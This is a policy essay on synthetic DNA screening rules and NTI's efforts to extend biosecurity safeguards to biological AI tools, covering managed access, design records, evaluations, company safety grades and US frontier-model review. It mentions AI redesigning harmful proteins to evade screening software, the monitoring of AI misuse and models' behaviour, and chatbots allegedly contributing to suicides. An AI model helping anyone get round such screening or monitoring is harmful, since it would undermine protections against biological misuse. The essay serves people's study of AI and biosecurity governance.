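The United States used conditions on research funding to move beyond voluntary screening. Under a framework issued in April 2024, scientists with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met its screening standards. The framework was based on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and its status became unclear. In May 2025 Trump signed a new order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed that deadline by 15 months.

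The White House finally issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) sets out the main changes. Suppliers to federally funded scientists must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers instead of accepting their claims of compliance. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

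Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. He also doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that screening is only one of many safeguards and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

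The policy's largest gap is privately funded science. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may screen everyone because that would be simpler than running two systems, but suppliers with only privately funded customers don't have that reason to screen.

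Closing the gap requires a law. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would extend screening to the private sector. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls it the first bipartisan bill to do so. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and pass the combined bill early in the session that begins in January 2027. A law would also be harder to undo than an executive policy, as the fate of the 2024 framework suggests.

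The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China and India have large markets and no national screening policy, although some big Chinese suppliers belong to the IGSC.

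### Whether a free tool makes a mandate easier

Because screening is voluntary, the careless companies where it matters most can ignore a free tool. Companies that install one because they care about biosecurity are likely to have been careful already, so on this view NTI spent years helping the suppliers that needed it least.

The best defence of NTI's approach is that a free tool makes compulsory screening affordable. A legislator who wants every supplier to screen can point to it when told that small companies can't pay. Hovde and colleagues use this argument to answer the fear that a mandate would entrench the largest suppliers. They also cite a British study that estimated £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on compulsory screening. That figure is uncertain because most of the benefit comes from preventing rare disasters, and nobody can observe how many disasters screening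 prevents.

Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, as the free-rider problem would suggest, because they already pay for screening and a law would make their competitors pay too. Their support may have helped the bills as much as the existence of a free tool did. Still, a mandate would be harder on small suppliers without an affordable tool, and NTI had a tool ready before governments decided to require one.

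The defence is less convincing on the cost of human review, which free software doesn't remove. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest cost was not knowing what counts as good enough screening. Clear rules from NIST could reduce that cost, which free software can't do. Hovde and colleagues also suggest giving approved screening organisations a secure list of institutions already registered with the US government to work with dangerous pathogens. If half of the 200 false alarms in the earlier example came from such institutions, the supplier would have about 100 left to investigate.

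## Applying the same steps to artificial intelligence

In September 2026 NTI wrote that it was "applying the same approach" it had taken in BIRRI to emerging technologies, and its examples were AI systems used in biology. Whether the approach would suit AI in general is a harder question.

### The three-legged stool and the Forum

A *biological AI tool* is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins. A vaccine team can use one to predict how a virus will evolve, but someone else could use the same ability to make a virus harder to treat.

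Jaime Yassif presented NTI's plan for AI tools at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity with A Three-legged Stool Approach* (2025) describes the plan's three parts. The first is technical safeguards, such as protections built into design tools. The second is global platforms where officials, scientists and companies share good practice. The third is incentives from governments and funders to use the safeguards.

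NTI's work on DNA fits this plan in hindsight, with the Common Mechanism as the first leg, IBBIS as the second and the new screening rules as the third. But large DNA suppliers were already screening orders when NTI started, while biological AI tools had no similar practice to build on. NTI (2025) reported that experts at the 2025 BIRRI meeting in Amsterdam found few safeguards available and wanted a "sandbox" in which to develop and test some.

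The AIxBio Global Forum is NTI's main platform for this work. NTI held a planning meeting in January 2024, arguing that no international body coordinated work on AI and biology (NTI, 2024). The Forum first met online that April. According to NTI, more than 25 people attended, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. Its output since then, listed in NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, consists mainly of regular surveys of new capabilities and a 2025 statement in which more than 35 experts called for action. The Forum can make recommendations, but it maintains no tool and has no power over developers.

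The stool, the Forum and the first proposal for managed access all date from Rohlfing's presidency. Managed access gives users different levels of access to a tool according to its risk and their legitimate need. NTI published the full framework for managed access and started its group on AI evaluations after she left in June 2025. It published its proposal for design records that August, so it probably did much of the work while she was still there.

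### Managed access to biological AI tools

NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) recommended a written framework for managed access, and Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, supplied one. They sort tools into four risk levels and distinguish between downloading a model and using it on someone else's computers:

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
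| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

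A full download includes the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model can do. A user who has them can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer cannot get the model back. With a hosted version, the developer keeps the weights and can watch for unusual use. The framework therefore requires less of people who use a hosted version.

The checks resemble those that DNA suppliers make on their customers. At level 2, a developer might confirm an email address and an institution. At level 3, it would also verify the person's identity and look for publications or other signs of scientific work, and at level 4 it would ask for project documents. For a risky DNA order, suppliers often also ask a biosafety officer to approve it. The framework is less strict because an AI tool produces only a design.

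The developer, or the platform that hosts the tool, decides how risky the tool is and who may use it. Carter and Butchello would prefer biosecurity experts to help assess the risk but acknowledge that many developers can't get that help. They therefore offer a list of misuse scenarios and some warning signs, such as the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature. As a result, developers who want many users assess the risks of their own tools. DNA suppliers were in a similar position until the American government decided to test their screening.

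Managed access also creates problems for researchers. People at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in the Global South, may struggle to prove they are legitimate. One person interviewed for the framework said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Many journals and funders expect open release, so a developer who restricts a tool may have fewer places to publish. Small academic groups also have to find money for hosting, legal advice and staff to check users.

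Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can make access fairer, because scientists without powerful computers or programming skills can use the tool. This is a good argument when people only want to run a model. Hosting helps less when scientists need to examine how the model works, although some hosts let users adapt a model with their own data.

The framework's main weakness is that one developer can undo another's caution by releasing a comparable tool. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) noted that such tools need less computing power to train than large language models do, and that developers often release them openly. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, favour identity checks over filters on a model's output, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. Their proposal supports NTI's emphasis on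 the user, but identity checks cannot restrict access once anyone can download the model.

Restrictions on training data would take effect before a tool is built. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares NTI's framework with a proposal in the journal *Science* to govern biological data. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described a biological AI tool as a condensed form of its data, which suggests that the two proposals belong together. Data controls can't do much about pathogen sequences that are already public, but they could still cover new experimental results.

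### Repairing screening and recording designs

Researchers also found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed them. After a joint effort to repair it, the software caught an average of 72% of the redesigned versions, and 97% of those most likely to work, according to NTI. The repair is good evidence for NTI's view that a screening tool needs a permanent maintainer. In an early use of managed access, Microsoft and IBBIS put the study's sensitive data and tools behind tiered checks instead of publishing everything, as Carter and Butchello describe.

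NTI's other response to unfamiliar sequences is to attach a record to each design. *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025), by NTI and the software company Lattice Automation, came with a software prototype that Lattice helped build. The prototype logs a design's origin, its edits, and the tools and users involved, then signs the record with a cryptographic key. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* explains that this helps suppliers, who would otherwise have to choose between a slow inquiry and filling an order they know little about.

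A signature can show that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but it can't show that the designer's purpose was harmless. A malicious designer could also use software that keeps no records. The records would therefore be most useful for quickly clearing orders from honest designers, leaving reviewers more time for the rest. That only works if most of them use the system, so NTI again needs wide voluntary adoption.

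### Comparing evaluations, and a second look at insurance

AI companies run tests, called *evaluations*, to find out whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. Two evaluators can get different results from the same model, for example because one set the model's reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max", and they may not report the setting when they publish the score.

In summer 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, formed a group to make such results easier to compare. Its members come from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) says the group plans a shared vocabulary and a template for reporting results. It separates three kinds of study. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, a safeguard evaluation tests whether controls block harmful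 help, and an uplift study measures how much better people perform with AI than without it. A model whose safeguards make it refuse every dangerous request may still have the dangerous ability.

None of these studies measures biological risk directly, because a person would also need materials, practical skill and a laboratory. The group will not certify models, audit companies or decide whether to release anything. Members may discuss only public information, which probably makes it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet. But this rule also excludes the unpublished results that may matter most in a company's decision to release a model.

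In October 2026, NTI returned to insurance, one of its five ideas from 2018. *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* considers research in which one company supplies the AI model, another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment. If something goes wrong, it is hard to say who should pay, and an infection could harm people in several countries. Better evaluations might provide part of the agreed standard that insurers lacked in 2018, although the new group's first products are far from enough for insurers to price the risk.

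### An index of AI companies

NTI's claim is about biology, so the comparisons below with AI in general are inferences from its record unless a source is cited.

The closest counterpart to the GHS Index is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a company survey. A panel of seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, which were averaged to give an overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the area covering preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, the best grade was a D+.

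Some of NTI's method carries over well to AI. Anyone can check that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, much as anyone can check whether a country lacks a law on dual-use research. An index of nine companies is also much quicker to update than one of 195 countries. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year, whereas the latest global GHS Index dates from 2021.

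Verification is harder, though, because a company's security measures, unlike a law, usually aren't public. The institute can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, and it has to assume their official reports are true. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. The experts also decide for themselves how to weight the indicators within each area, and their individual grades are confidential, so a reader can't rework the results as a user of the GHS Index can. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably disagree with that policy.

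There is little sign that the grades have changed what companies do. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, one received a higher overall grade and four received lower ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

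AI companies are reluctant to pause for a reason similar to the one that kept DNA suppliers from screening. A company that pauses alone is at a disadvantage while its competitors carry on, and a poor grade doesn't change that. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they endorse the option of a pause, but only if rivals in several countries stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

### Chips, hosted models and copied weights

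DNA screening works because a supplier has to make and ship something for every order. AI has two possible chokepoints, the first of which is computing power. Training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable at a given time, takes so many specialised chips that few companies can do it, and a government could check those companies before they train or release one. These checks would reveal little about who uses the model afterwards, and they would miss many of the smaller biological tools.

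The second is access to hosted models, which is closer to DNA screening. Users send requests to a company's computers, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described misuse attempts and said it had disrupted each one. That is encouraging, but Anthropic can only report the attempts it noticed.

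The number of requests is also far larger than the number of DNA orders. Suppose a company receives 100 million harmless requests a day and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand, both figures chosen for illustration:

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000

Reviewing every flag at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or a day's work for some 2,100 people. So while a DNA supplier can telephone a customer about a strange order, an AI company has to leave most such decisions to software and save human reviewers for the worst cases.

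Both chokepoints fail once somebody publishes the weights. A DNA supplier that starts screening can check every later order, but a developer that restricts a model can do nothing about copies people have already downloaded. Laboratories can also avoid DNA suppliers by using benchtop machines, but they still need chemicals and someone who can operate the machine. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights.

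Checks on users also help only when the danger comes from the user. NTI stressed that the Anthropic report was "not a story about AI systems running amok". But NTI's article on insurance mentions lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to users' suicides, and identity checks would not have prevented those deaths. The AI Safety Index also grades companies on whether they monitor their models for misbehaviour during internal use, when there is no outside customer to check.

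NTI's main tools for DNA and biological AI deal with deliberate misuse. They are a reasonable model for keeping dangerous abilities from malicious people, but a poor one for making an AI system itself behave safely, a problem that in biology would mostly fall under biosafety.

### Shared tests and an organisation to keep them

Common evaluations would be AI's counterpart to the Common Mechanism. With them, governments and customers could compare models, and developers would not each have to invent their own tests. NTI could build commec around governments' lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, but there is no equally settled list of dangerous AI abilities. Also, a test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be too easy next year.

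Commec's code is public, but AI tests are also harder to share openly. If an evaluator publishes its questions, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well only for that reason. Someone therefore has to write new questions for a shared test and keep them private, and companies in rival countries would have to trust whoever that is. The group that NTI formed with Concordia avoids this problem by sharing methods and reporting rules instead of the tests, which is probably as much as American and Chinese evaluators can manage for now.

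Cost is less of an obstacle for AI companies than it was for DNA suppliers. A supplier pays to screen every order, while an AI company pays to evaluate each new model, which costs little compared with training a frontier model. Free tests would help university groups that build biological tools more than they would help these companies.

An AI equivalent of IBBIS would also have to open much faster than IBBIS did, which took about four years to get from a proposal to an office in Geneva. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of the model's public release. An organisation that spent four years designing its first tests would probably open with tests for obsolete models. Experts can meet quickly, and NTI's Forum went from planning to a first meeting in three months, but running private tests also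 requires secure computers and permanent staff.

The concern about trust that led IBBIS to base itself in Switzerland would arise again with AI. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by an American government laboratory. Meanwhile, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. If each developer can choose and pay its own auditor, the auditors will have a commercial reason to be lenient.

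### The American "voluntary framework"

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models before release. National security agencies were to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a review process that developers could join voluntarily (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The order says it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing" (NYU Stern, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without statutory authority.

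The government has influenced releases anyway. It used export controls to suspend Fable 5. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

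DNA screening was voluntary in practice, since a supplier that ignored the government's guidance faced no penalty. The AI framework probably reaches a larger share of the companies it is meant for, because there are only a few frontier developers and each has seen what the government can do to a new product.

A DNA supplier can read the guidance and install commec, and outsiders can examine both. But the administration has not published the AI framework, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*. It is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Secret rules are likely to leave a new AI company with the same uncertainty about standards that DNA suppliers named as their biggest cost. The order's classified test measures cyber capabilities, so passing it would reveal little about a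 model's usefulness for biological misuse.

Congress may replace the framework with a law. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before any release. Legislators who wanted to require DNA screening could point to more than a decade of public guidance and a free screening tool. For AI, the government began holding back models before it had published any rules, and Congress has much less publicly documented practice to draw on.
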